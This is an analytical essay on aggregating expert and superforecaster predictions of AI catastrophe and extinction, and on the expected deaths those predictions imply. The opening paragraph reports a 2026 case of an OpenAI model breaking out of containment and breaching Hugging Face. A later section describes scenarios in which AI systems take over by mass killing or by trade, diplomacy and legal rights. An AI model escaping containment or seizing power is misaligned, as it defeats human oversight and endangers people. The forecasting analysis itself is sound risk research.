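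Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions that in July an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The US government had already suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June, two days after the LEAP survey closed. LEAP's experts and superforecasters had given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order didn't count because both models were already out. Governments can evidently act quickly, but limiting who may use a model mainly prevents misuse and does less to stop a model that acts on its own.

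### Takeover without mass death

Disempowerment without mass deaths would be neither an AI catastrophe nor an extinction, so it isn't counted in q. The 2023 study is the best source on how disempowerment relates to the deadlier outcomes, because its 22 participants forecast several kinds of harm.

Over the eight-week project, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the groups were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. These harms include extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

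The sceptics did not think that AI was safe. They gave a 4% chance to a large fall in well-being by 2100 because of misuse, twice the concerned group's figure. They also gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, close to the concerned group's 88%. But some of them thought that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. The sceptics as a group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the concerned group expected it in 2045.

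The comparison changes both the deadline and the list of outcomes, so it can't show that the groups agree about the danger and disagree only about the date. A sceptic could reach 30% by expecting centuries of misery under badly used AI, while a concerned participant could reach 40% by expecting extinction before 2100.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the study's definition of existential catastrophe. He thought only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover would involve extinction or a lasting collapse of the population or the economy. He expected an AI in power to run a rapidly growing economy and keep some people alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while taking over, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In others, they gain power through trade, diplomacy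 or legal rights and never find mass killing useful.

Josh Rosenberg, who led the study, replied that the team had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for judging whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had happened or humanity had lost its long-term potential. The team's advisers who were concerned about AI risk thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the risk. Rosenberg accepted that the definition needed work and asked for help with takeover questions in future studies. Greenblatt suggested testing whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people.

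The forecasts partly support Rosenberg. Anyone who shared Greenblatt's ratio would have to give takeover four times the probability of the study's existential catastrophe. The median concerned participant would have to put takeover at 80%, and the most worried one, who finished at 55% for existential catastrophe, at an impossible 220%. Most of the group therefore probably expected a takeover to be deadlier than Greenblatt did. But the distinction between takeover and existential catastrophe mattered to some of them. One participant lowered their forecast because they had come to think a takeover more likely to stop short of existential catastrophe.

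Greenblatt's view doesn't imply a particular q. Suppose that 25 takeovers out of 100 end in extinction. If the other 75 each kill at least a tenth of humanity but leave survivors, q for takeovers is 25%. If all 75 are peaceful, none counts as a catastrophe, and q is 100%. A forecaster who becomes more optimistic about AI systems sparing people could therefore end up with a higher or lower q, depending on whether she now expects a peaceful takeover or one that kills many people but leaves survivors.

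## Group medians, group means and individual ratios

The q values of 18% for the tournament's superforecasters and 25% for its AI experts come from dividing one group median by another. This works well if everyone in the group roughly agrees on how lethal an AI catastrophe would be. But if some forecasters picture a rogue AI and others picture a war or an accident, the ratio may differ from every forecaster's own estimate of q.

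### Three forecasters

Suppose a group has three members, who give these probabilities.

| Forecaster | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Catastrophe-to-extinction ratio | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 2 | 50% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 2 | 50% |
| C | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 0.5% |

A's and B's probabilities of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten, but both think a catastrophe would have a 50% chance of ending in extinction. C thinks a catastrophe is more likely than either A or B does, but that humanity would almost certainly survive it.

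The median for catastrophe is B's 10%, and the median for extinction is A's 0.5%. Dividing them gives a ratio of 20, or a q of 5%. Nobody in the group gave that q, and two of the three think it is ten times as high. The mismatch arises because the two medians come from different people. If C had also given the highest answer on extinction, both medians would have been B's, and the ratio would at least have matched B's view.

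Dividing first and then taking the median avoids this. The individual ratios are 2, 2 and 200, so the median is 2, which shows how a typical member of the group sees the severity of an AI catastrophe. Averaging the ratios would be a mistake, because C's 200 pulls the average up to 68. Averaging the three values of q instead gives 33.5%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3. The average therefore depends heavily on whether we use the ratios or q, while the median is consistent, because a ratio of 2 corresponds to a q of 50%.

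A third method is to average the group's answers to each question and then divide. The mean for catastrophe is 10.33% and the mean for extinction is 1.87%, so the ratio of means is about 5.5 and q is 18%. This is the same as averaging the three values of q after weighting each by that person's probability of catastrophe:

q = (1 × 50% + 10 × 50% + 20 × 0.5%) ÷ 31 = 18%

C gets 20 of the 31 units of weight, nearly two-thirds. This makes sense if we trust all three equally beforehand. C thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than A or B did, so a catastrophe would be evidence for C's view, which includes the expectation that some people would survive.

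### What the tournament's medians leave open

Very different groups could have produced the superforecasters' medians for 2100, which were 2.13% for AI catastrophe and 0.38% for AI extinction (a ratio of 5.6). Here are two hypothetical groups of three with these medians.

| Group | Answers (catastrophe, extinction) | Individual ratios | Median individual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.38%, 0.38%; 2.13%, 0.1%; 3%, 3% | 1; 21; 1 | 1 |
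| Second | 1%, 0.001%; 2.13%, 0.38%; 20%, 0.4% | 1,000; 5.6; 50 | 50 |

The typical forecaster in the first group thinks every AI catastrophe would end in extinction, while the typical forecaster in the second thinks one in 50 would. The real 88 superforecasters were probably less unusual than either group, but the medians can't show how close the typical individual ratio was to 5.6.

Nobody appears to have published individual catastrophe-to-extinction ratios from the 2022 tournament. Hadshar reports the AI forecasts as group medians. But the Forecasting Research Institute has released the raw data, so someone could match each person's two answers for 2100, leave out anyone who answered only one question, and find the median for superforecasters and experts separately. Calculating q would be better than calculating the ratio, because seven of the tournament's 163 forecasts of AI extinction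 were exactly zero. A forecaster who gives catastrophe 2% and extinction zero has a q of zero, but calculating her ratio would require dividing by zero.

The spread of individual values would be as useful as the median. If most fell between 10% and 30%, the tournament's q would reflect a widely shared view, but if half were near 1% and half near 60%, it would fall between the values of two groups who expect different kinds of disaster.

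The Forecasting Research Institute has already done this kind of calculation on another question. Respondents to the 2026 LEAP survey gave the probability of a catastrophe from any cause and the probability of one from AI, and the institute divided each person's AI figure by that person's total. The median expert attributes 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

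In the rapid scenario, the cruder method of dividing the group medians happens to give the same result. The experts' median forecasts were 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause, and 10 ÷ 15 is also 67%. So dividing medians doesn't always mislead, but we know it worked here only because the institute also calculated the individual ratios.

The 67% concerns what causes catastrophes, not whether anyone survives them, so it is not a value of q. But an AI catastrophe is one kind of catastrophe, much as AI extinction is (almost always) one kind of AI catastrophe, so the institute could calculate each person's q in the same way if it added an extinction question to the survey.

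### Why expected deaths need means

If forecasters agree on how many people would die, averaging their expected deaths gives the same answer as multiplying their mean probability by the death toll. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the three forecasters' probabilities of extinction imply 41 million, 410 million and 8.2 million expected deaths. The average is 153 million, which is also 8.2 billion multiplied by their mean probability of 1.87%. Using the median probability of 0.5% would give 41 million, about a quarter as many.

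The argument for using the mean is that we don't know which of the three forecasters is right. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability of extinction is the average of their probabilities. The median can't be interpreted this way. It is useful for describing a group because it resists extreme answers, but it doesn't show how high the highest answers are, and those may account for most of the expected deaths.

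Forecasters may also disagree about how many people a non-extinction catastrophe would kill. If they do, we have to multiply each forecaster's probability by their own estimated toll before averaging. Suppose A and B expect such a catastrophe to kill half of humanity and C expects it to kill 12%. Averaging the three products gives about 140 million expected deaths from non-extinction catastrophes. Multiplying the average probability by the average toll gives about 259 million, because it combines C's high probability with the large tolls that A and B expect.

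Medians and means differ widely in real surveys too, such as AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the tournament, using means instead of medians would probably raise the extinction figure by a larger factor than the catastrophe figure, because small probabilities have more room to rise. The experts' median for catastrophe was 12%, so their mean can't be more than about 56%, or 4.7 times the median, even if everyone in the upper half answered 100%. For extinction, where the median was 3%, the same limit is about 17 times the median. A q based on the tournament's means would therefore probably be somewhat higher than 25%, though these limits don't prove it.

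### The geometric mean of odds

Many people who combine forecasts prefer a different average, the geometric mean of odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The geometric mean multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the square root for two people or the cube root for three, and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For 10% and 1%, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, whereas the ordinary mean is 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this pair as its example and argues for the ordinary mean.

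For A, B and C, the geometric mean of odds gives 6.1% for catastrophe and 0.64% for extinction, a ratio of 9.6. An advantage of this method is that the order of dividing and averaging hardly matters. The geometric mean of the three individual ratios is 9.3, which differs from 9.6 only because it is calculated from probabilities rather than odds.

Its main weakness here is that its probabilities for extinction and for a catastrophe with survivors don't add up to its probability for catastrophe. They should, because every AI catastrophe has one of those two outcomes. The table combines the three people's forecasts for each outcome separately.

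| Method | Extinction | Non-extinction catastrophe | Sum of the two | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.64% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Mean | 1.87% | 8.47% | 10.33% | 10.33% |

Of the three methods, only the ordinary mean gives the same probability of a non-extinction catastrophe whether we combine people's answers directly or subtract the group's probability of extinction from its probability of catastrophe. The medians give 5% one way and 9.5% the other, and using the higher figure would nearly double the expected deaths from catastrophes with survivors.

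*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same objection with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, each event should get a probability of one third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A commenter proposed scaling the results up to add to 100%. The reply was that an event's probability would then depend on which other events we had asked about, which seems a bad property for a forecast of human extinction.

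### Should a few high answers dominate?

When most answers are tiny, the mean depends mainly on the few large ones. If one of the 88 superforecasters changed her answer from near zero to 100%, the group's mean probability of extinction would rise by 1.1 percentage points, about three times the group's median of 0.38%.

A commenter on the same essay thought this absurd and gave the example of a lottery. Nine people say a ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket an excellent investment. In this case we know the tenth person is wrong, and we should ignore him.

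Another commenter answered with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine consider how long the sequence is and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The numbers are the same as in the lottery, so no formula that uses only the numbers can handle both cases, and we also have to know why people gave the answers they did.

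AI extinction seems more like the lottery to methodical sceptics and more like the virus to worried experts, but neither comparison is very good. There is no known probability to check the high answers against, as there is with a lottery, and no database in which to look up the right answer, so we have no good reason to discard either the high or the low answers. Ignoring the high ones is the riskier mistake for someone calculating expected deaths, because a one-in-ten chance that a forecaster who says 20% is right adds two percentage points to the probability of extinction.

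The geometric mean of odds has the opposite problem, since a few extremely low answers can dominate it. A single answer of zero makes the whole result zero, so people who use this method have to drop or change such answers. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay based on a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%. As the essay notes, someone who answered 99.9% then counted as more certain than someone who answered 100%. For extinction by 2100, changing zero to 1% would move the least worried superforecasters above the median.

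That essay also shows how much an estimate can depend on the method. Its survey asked about the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI if someone builds AGI. The mean answer was 23.2%, and multiplying the mean answers for six steps gave 18.7%. The essay's own "best estimate" is 1.6%. It treats each step's probability as uncertain and points out that a single low probability makes the final risk low, so most combinations of the answers describe fairly safe worlds. It concludes that "means are misleading" and that the risk in our world is more likely than not below 3%.

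The conclusion about most worlds can be correct even if 1.6% is the wrong number for expected deaths. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 30% risk of catastrophe or one with a 0.1% risk. The geometric mean of odds gives about 2%, but the chance of catastrophe is 15%, because we have a 50% chance of being in the dangerous world. The essay's distribution is more useful for its other purpose, arguing for more spending on finding out which kind of world we live in.

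### Which method forecasts best

The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the aim is to forecast a single question accurately. In the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, SimonM reports that the median and the average of log odds both far outperform the mean in the cases he cares about. Another commenter simulated forecasters who follow the same stream of news but stop following it at different times. Those who stop later tend to know more and give more extreme answers, so a method that gives extreme answers more influence does better.

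Other evidence suggests that the choice matters less. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on three datasets and found that most had very similar accuracy, although the majority beat both the simple average and the median. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on questions from the 2022 tournament that have since resolved, medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants.

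None of these averages is right if forecasters have independent evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, find separate evidence against a claim, and each end at 25%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say 10%, which is lower than either expert's answer. If the experts had started at 10% and each risen to 25%, the combined answer would be 50%. The tournament's participants spent months reading one another's arguments, so they shared much of their evidence, and it would be hard to justify a group answer outside the range of the individual answers.

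## Expected deaths implied by the two probabilities

An AI catastrophe either kills everyone or leaves survivors, so its expected deaths are the sum of two parts. Let C be the probability of AI catastrophe, E the probability of AI extinction, and m the mean toll, which is the average fraction of humanity killed by a catastrophe with survivors. Extinction contributes E, because it kills everyone. A catastrophe with survivors has probability C − E, and contributes that probability multiplied by m. Together they give:

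expected fraction killed = E + (C − E) × m

The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for C and 3% for E by 2100. If m is 30%, extinction contributes 3% and catastrophes with survivors contribute 9% × 30%, or 2.7%. Expected deaths are therefore 5.7% of humanity, or about 467 million people out of 8.2 billion. This is an average over three very different outcomes: an 88% chance of no AI catastrophe, a 9% chance of one that kills about 2.5 billion people on average, and a 3% chance of one that kills all 8.2 billion.

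To get extinction's share of expected deaths, we divide the extinction part by the total. Only m and q, the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction, affect the result:

extinction's share = q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × m)

For the experts, q is 25%, so the share is 25 ÷ (25 + 22.5), or 53%. Someone who thought both outcomes a tenth as likely would expect a tenth as many deaths but calculate the same share.

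Extinction accounts for more than half of expected deaths when m is below the break-even toll, q ÷ (1 − q). For the experts, the break-even toll is 25 ÷ 75, or 33%.

By definition, every catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, so m must be between 10% and 100%. Extinction therefore always accounts for most expected deaths if q is above 50%, and never does if q is below about 9%. Between those values, whether it does depends on m. The tournament's values of q for 2100, 18% and 25%, are both in this range.

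### Extinction's share in each forecast

The table applies the formula to the tournament medians that Hadshar reports and to the Metaculus chain of conditional questions as of autumn 2025. It uses two values of m, the lowest possible, 10%, and a more moderate 30%.

| Forecast | C | E | Share if m = 10% | Share if m = 30% | Break-even m | Expected deaths (m = 10% to 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
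| AI experts, 2100 | 12% | 3% | 77% | 53% | 33% | 320–467 million |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 68% | 42% | 22% | 46–74 million |
| Top-scoring experts, 2100 | 3% | 0.24% | 47% | 22% | 9% | 42–88 million |
| Top-scoring superforecasters, 2100 | 1.82% | 0.088% | 34% | 14% | 5% | 21–50 million |
| AI experts, 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 74% | 48% | 28% | 122–186 million |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 30% | 13% | 4% | 8–20 million |
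| AI experts, 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 38% | 17% | 6% | 4–10 million |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 9% | 3% | 1% | 89,000–252,000 |
| Metaculus, 2100 | 8.9% | 2.7% (95% fall) | 81% | 59% | 43% | 270–373 million |

Nobody asked the tournament's participants for m, so both values are assumptions. The table also uses group medians, although expected deaths should be calculated from means. This matters most for the superforecasters' 2030 row. If one of the 88 superforecasters had answered 10% for extinction, the mean would be at least 0.11%, more than a thousand times the median.

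In the experts' forecasts for 2100, extinction accounts for most expected deaths at both values of m, though only narrowly when m is 30%. In the superforecasters' forecasts, it accounts for most of them at the lower value but not at 30%, because their break-even toll is 22%. For the top scorers in both groups, the break-even toll is below 10%, so extinction can't account for most of the deaths. A reader who gives the top scorers more weight would therefore expect most of the deaths to come from catastrophes that humanity survives.

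The deadline has a similar effect. Under the superforecasters' medians for 2050, at least 70% of expected deaths come from catastrophes with survivors, whatever the value of m. The experts' medians for 2050 are much closer to their medians for 2100. Whether extinction accounts for most expected deaths before mid-century therefore depends mainly on which group is right about how soon AI could kill everyone.

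Some results don't depend on m. Extinction alone contributes 246 million expected deaths by 2100 on the experts' medians and 31 million on the superforecasters', and m only determines how many deaths are added to these figures. Extinction's share of expected deaths can't fall below q, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The total depends more on which group's forecasts we use than on m. Raising m from 10% to 30% adds about half to the experts' total and two-thirds to the superforecasters', while the experts' total is six or seven times the superforecasters'.

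When a survey asks only about catastrophe, we can still say that expected deaths are between a tenth of C and C. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel of experts gave a 2% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Expected deaths are therefore between 16 million and 164 million with slow progress, and between 82 million and 820 million with rapid progress. These ranges are wide only because we don't know how deadly a catastrophe would be.

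### How many people a survivable catastrophe would kill

An m of 10% is possible only if every catastrophe with survivors kills exactly 10% of humanity, the threshold. Some would surely kill a quarter or a half, so m must be higher, but we have to guess how much higher.

One way to guess m is to assume a power law, in which multiplying the death toll by a given number always divides the probability by the same amount. The experts' median probability is four times as high for the deaths of a tenth of humanity as for the deaths of all of it, and a power law through those two points gives an m of 30%. The same method gives 28% for the superforecasters and 23% for the top-scoring superforecasters, so 30% is a reasonable middle value for the table.

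But the power law is only a convenient assumption. If every death toll between 10% and 100% were equally likely, m would be 55%, and extinction's share of expected deaths would fall to 38% for the experts and 28% for the superforecasters. The forecasts provide no evidence for choosing between these distributions. Real AI catastrophes might not fit any smooth curve, because accidents and wars could cluster near the 10% threshold while a hostile AI might kill nearly everyone.

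In the 2023 follow-up to the tournament, the sceptics' median probability was 1% for the death of more than 60% of humanity and 0.12% for existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs, at least 0.88 percentage points of the 1% must come from disasters that kill more than 60% of humanity without being existential. These disasters add at least 0.53% of humanity to expected deaths, while existential catastrophe adds at most 0.12%. Existential catastrophe therefore accounts for at most 19% of the sceptics' expected deaths, and less once we include disasters that kill between 10% and 60% of humanity.

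The concerned group gave 32% and 20%, for which the same calculation gives a maximum of 74%. Their share could still be well over half, depending on how many less deadly catastrophes they expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says that nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, so the sceptics' result suggests that at least some superforecasters picture survivable AI catastrophes that kill most of humanity. If that view was common among the tournament's superforecasters, m was probably above their break-even toll of 22%. But the organisers chose the sceptics for their strong disagreement with the concerned group, so the sceptics' views may not be typical.

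### Deaths from near-extinction

The Metaculus row isn't directly comparable with the others because it counts a 95% fall in population as extinction. This makes little difference to the number of deaths, since killing 95% of 8.2 billion people means 7.8 billion deaths, only 5% fewer than extinction. But it makes a large difference to the share of deaths we attribute to extinction.

*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, derives a 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and reports a 50% chance that such a catastrophe would reduce the population by 95%. That implies a 6.6% chance of a 95% fall. The comparison also includes Metaculus's 2% forecast for AI reducing the population below 5,000. Subtracting this from 6.6% gives a 4.6% chance of a disaster that kills almost everyone but leaves more than 5,000 people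 alive.

The next table breaks down the expected deaths implied by these forecasts and by those from autumn 2025. It assumes that near-extinctions kill exactly 95% of people and less deadly catastrophes kill exactly 10%.

| Outcome of the AI catastrophe | Share of expected deaths, earlier forecasts | Share of expected deaths, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | 28% | 61% |
| At least 95% killed, more than 5,000 survivors | 62% | 20% |
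| Less than 95% killed | 9% | 19% |

Extinction's share of expected deaths more than doubled, even though the forecast for extinction stayed at 2%, because the chance of near-extinction fell. Metaculus users had become less convinced that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people. The combined share of extinction and near-extinction changed much less, from 91% to 81%. If the less deadly catastrophes kill 30% of people on average instead of 10%, the combined share is 76% in the earlier forecasts and 59% in the later ones.

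The number of deaths from disasters that kill nearly everyone is therefore more informative for counting deaths than the number from extinction. The Metaculus forecasts are also more consistent about the first number. They show that m may be quite high. It is at least 45% on the earlier forecasts, because so many of the survivable catastrophes are near-extinctions, and at least 18% on the later ones.

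The combined share still depends on the date of the forecast. In October 2024, Metaculus users gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95%. At that probability, such falls account for 96% of expected deaths if other catastrophes kill 10% of the population, and 88% if they kill 30%. By August 2025 the forecast was 22%, which lowers those shares to 74% and 48%. The latest of these forecasts, from autumn 2025, was 30%, which is between the earlier two.

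Weighting forecasters by their track records gives a higher figure than the recent community forecasts. In September 2023, the weighted forecasts in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 6.16% and the probability of AI reducing the human population by at least 95% at 3.39%. Near-extinction or worse therefore made up more than half of the probability of catastrophe, and would account for most of the expected deaths however many people the other catastrophes killed.

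By June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that if a global catastrophe happened, AI would be the cause, down from 27% in autumn 2025. If nothing else changed, this drop would lower expected deaths by about 7% without changing any share of the total.

### Disasters below the 10% threshold

The formula leaves out AI disasters that kill fewer than 820 million people, though such a disaster could still be far deadlier than the Second World War. The 10% threshold is a convention. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a paper on possible causes of extinction, notes that one well-known definition of a global catastrophe requires 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

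To include smaller disasters, we need an exceedance curve, which gives, for each death toll, the probability of a disaster that kills at least that many people. C is the height of the curve at 820 million deaths, and E is its height at the far end. The curve can't rise as the toll increases, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Forecasts are not always consistent with this. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found that Manifold traders gave AI a 55% chance of killing at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance of killing at least 10,000, though fewer than 15 people had traded on each question.

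A power law lets us estimate the deaths between two points on the curve. Suppose P₁ is the chance of at least one million deaths and P₂ is the chance of at least 820 million. The steepness of the curve, a, is

a = ln(P₁ ÷ P₂) ÷ ln(820)

and the expected deaths from disasters between the two tolls, in millions, are

a ÷ (1 − a) × (820 × P₂ − 1 × P₁)

The table works this out for two hypothetical curves.

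| | Shallow curve (hypothetical) | Steep curve (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 1 million deaths | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of at least 820 million deaths | 10% | 2% |
| Steepness, a | 0.103 | 0.480 |
| Expected deaths from disasters between the two | 9.4 million | 14.7 million |
| Minimum expected deaths from larger disasters | 82 million | 16.4 million |

On the shallow curve, half of the disasters that kill at least a million people kill at least 820 million, so most of the expected deaths come from disasters that large, and smaller ones add little. On the steep curve, only one in 25 kills that many, and smaller disasters contribute almost as many expected deaths as the minimum from larger ones.

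That minimum assumes that no larger disaster kills more than 820 million people. If instead 18% of catastrophes ended in extinction, as the superforecasters' medians imply, and the rest killed a tenth of humanity, the larger disasters on the steep curve would contribute 43 million expected deaths. Smaller disasters would then account for about a quarter of all expected deaths.

Allowing for repeated disasters, by contrast, raises expected deaths. If million-death disasters happen independently, a 50% chance of at least one means an average of 0.69 rather than 0.5, because more than one could happen. Adjusting both ends of the steep curve for this raises expected deaths in smaller disasters from 14.7 million to about 18 million.

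Most of these deaths come from disasters not far below the threshold. On the steep curve, disasters that kill between one million and 10 million people contribute only about 1.1 million of the 14.7 million expected deaths. Lowering the threshold to 10 million deaths would therefore include nearly all the expected deaths that the 10% threshold misses, as long as a power law is roughly right.

Few surveys ask about the probability of several different death tolls, so it is hard to tell which curve is more realistic. The medians in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 poll form a shallow curve, with a 10% chance that superintelligent AI kills at least a million people and a 5% chance that it kills at least a billion. A power law between those points implies about 5.6 million expected deaths from disasters that kill between a million and a billion people, compared with at least 50 million from disasters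 that kill a billion or more.

More recent forecasts suggest a steeper curve. In 2024, Samotsvety gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year within ten years. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave a 0.88% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The first figure is more than 11 times the second despite its earlier deadline, which puts the steepness between those of the two hypothetical curves, or possibly beyond the steep one. This comparison is a weak basis for choosing between the curves because the forecasts come from different groups.

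The harm-event forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the Delphi results in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* can't go on the curve because both include harms that kill nobody.

### A curve built from Metaculus forecasts

In *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, Grilo (2022) built exceedance curves for AI and five other kinds of catastrophe, mainly to estimate the chance of extinction. The curve for AI also implies an expected number of deaths.

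Grilo's curve has four points. The middle two come from Metaculus forecasts of a 9.6% chance that AI kills more than 10% of the population this century and a 7.2% chance that it kills more than 95%. For the end points, Grilo set the probability at 100% for a loss of zero and at 0% for the loss of the whole population, then joined all four points with straight lines. This makes all tolls within each range equally likely, as Grilo notes, so the average toll in a range is its midpoint.

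| Population loss from AI | Probability | Average toll | Expected fraction killed | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 90.4% | 5% | 4.5% | 35% |
| 10–95% | 2.4% | 52.5% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 95–100% | 7.2% | 97.5% | 7.0% | 55% |

Disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity account for more than a third of expected deaths, or about 371 million people. This figure comes from drawing a straight line from 100% at zero deaths to 9.6% at a tenth of humanity, and no forecaster predicted it. At its midpoint, the line implies a 55% chance that AI kills more than 410 million people. It also implies a 91% chance that AI kills more than 82 million.

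Most of the 371 million expected deaths come from assuming a straight line, not from assuming certainty at its starting point. If AI has a 20% chance of killing a million people, and a power law joins that point to Grilo's 9.6%, disasters between the two tolls contribute about 10 million expected deaths instead of 371 million, and their share falls from 35% to 1.4%. Even if AI were certain to kill a million people, the power law would give only 42 million.

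The assumed distribution of deaths within the middle range matters less here. A power law would reduce its average toll from 52.5% to 36%, but the range has only a 2.4% probability on Grilo's curve, so the total expected toll would fall by less than half a percentage point. In the tournament forecasts, where most catastrophes leave more than a few survivors, the choice of distribution can determine whether extinction accounts for most of the expected deaths.

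The straight line has a smaller effect on Grilo's estimate of extinction. Oddly, population losses below 10% contribute more to the chance that AI leads to extinction (0.040 percentage points) than losses of 10% to 95% do (0.016 points), because the curve makes the smaller losses so likely. Together they make up only 2% of Grilo's 2.84% chance of extinction, so correcting the straight line would barely change the result.

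Nearly all of that 2.84% comes from disasters that kill at least 95% of people and whose survivors then die out. The curve gives no chance that AI kills everyone outright, because it reaches zero at a loss of 100%. Grilo estimates the survivors' chances using guesses by Luisa Rodriguez, who had studied whether humanity could recover from the collapse of civilisation. She thought that, if infrastructure and the climate were intact, extinction would become more likely than not only when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people were left. That may be reasonable for survivors of a pandemic, but if an AI were still trying to kill people, the survivors' chances would be much worse and Grilo's estimate would be too low.

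### The most likely disaster and the one with most expected deaths

The most likely kind of disaster does not necessarily account for the most expected deaths. On Grilo's curves, nuclear war and AI each have a 9.6% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity, but the chance of killing more than 95% is 7.2% for AI and only 0.38% for nuclear war. Among disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, AI accounts for about 1.6 times as many expected deaths as nuclear war. Disasters that kill more than 95% contribute 85% of those expected deaths for AI and 7% for nuclear war.

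The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but less likely to cause extinction. Whether AI or nuclear weapons account for more expected deaths depends on m.

| Superforecasters, 2100 | Expected deaths if m = 10% | Expected deaths if m = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 46 million | 74 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 38 million | 103 million |

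If m, the mean share of humanity killed in a survivable catastrophe, is the same for both, AI causes more expected deaths when m is below about 14%, and nuclear weapons cause more when it is above. The mean could also differ between the two. If a survivable nuclear catastrophe killed 20% of humanity on average and a survivable AI catastrophe killed 30%, nuclear weapons would cause 70 million expected deaths and AI 74 million. The superforecasters' medians therefore don't establish that AI is the greater threat to people alive at the time, although their median probability of extinction is higher for AI.

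*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Tamay's summary of the Metaculus series, draws a similar distinction. It names nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a major catastrophe, and AI as by far the largest source of extinction-level risk. But this text no longer matches the table beside it, which was updated in September 2023 and puts AI first for both. The table gives AI a 6.16% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 2.86% for nuclear war and 1.52% for engineered pathogens. On those forecasts, AI has more expected deaths than nuclear war whatever the mean death tolls are, because AI's near-extinctions alone would contribute more than nuclear war would even if every nuclear catastrophe killed everyone.

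The same distinction applies among AI disasters. The most likely ones are fairly small, such as an error that disables a power grid. If the 2026 expert panel's 62% chance of a harm event by 2050 meant a single event that killed 50 people, it would add 31 expected deaths. Even the panel's 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 under slow progress adds at least 8 million. Harm events could be numerous and much deadlier, but a hundred events that killed 10,000 people each would still kill only a million.

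Smaller disasters still matter. They are easier to study and may be cheaper to prevent. But someone who wants to reduce expected deaths can't set priorities by likelihood alone.

### Who the total includes

Expected deaths count only people alive when the disaster happens. The figures here use today's population of 8.2 billion. If a catastrophe happened in 2090 and the population were 10 billion, the number of deaths would be 22% higher, but extinction's share of expected deaths would stay the same. Most people alive today will have died of other causes by 2100, so many of those counted haven't been born yet.

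The total also leaves out later generations. *Extinction of the human species* notes that longtermists, who give great moral importance to the distant future, stress the value that extinction would destroy.

Counting future people can reverse the results for the groups that think extinction least likely. If m is 30%, the top-scoring superforecasters' medians imply about six times as many expected deaths from survivable catastrophes as from extinction. Extinction would still be the larger expected harm to anyone who considers it more than about six times as bad as the 8.2 billion deaths it would cause, which is equivalent to adding about 40 billion future lives to those deaths. For the superforecasters' 2030 forecasts, the multiple is about 30, or roughly 240 billion future lives.

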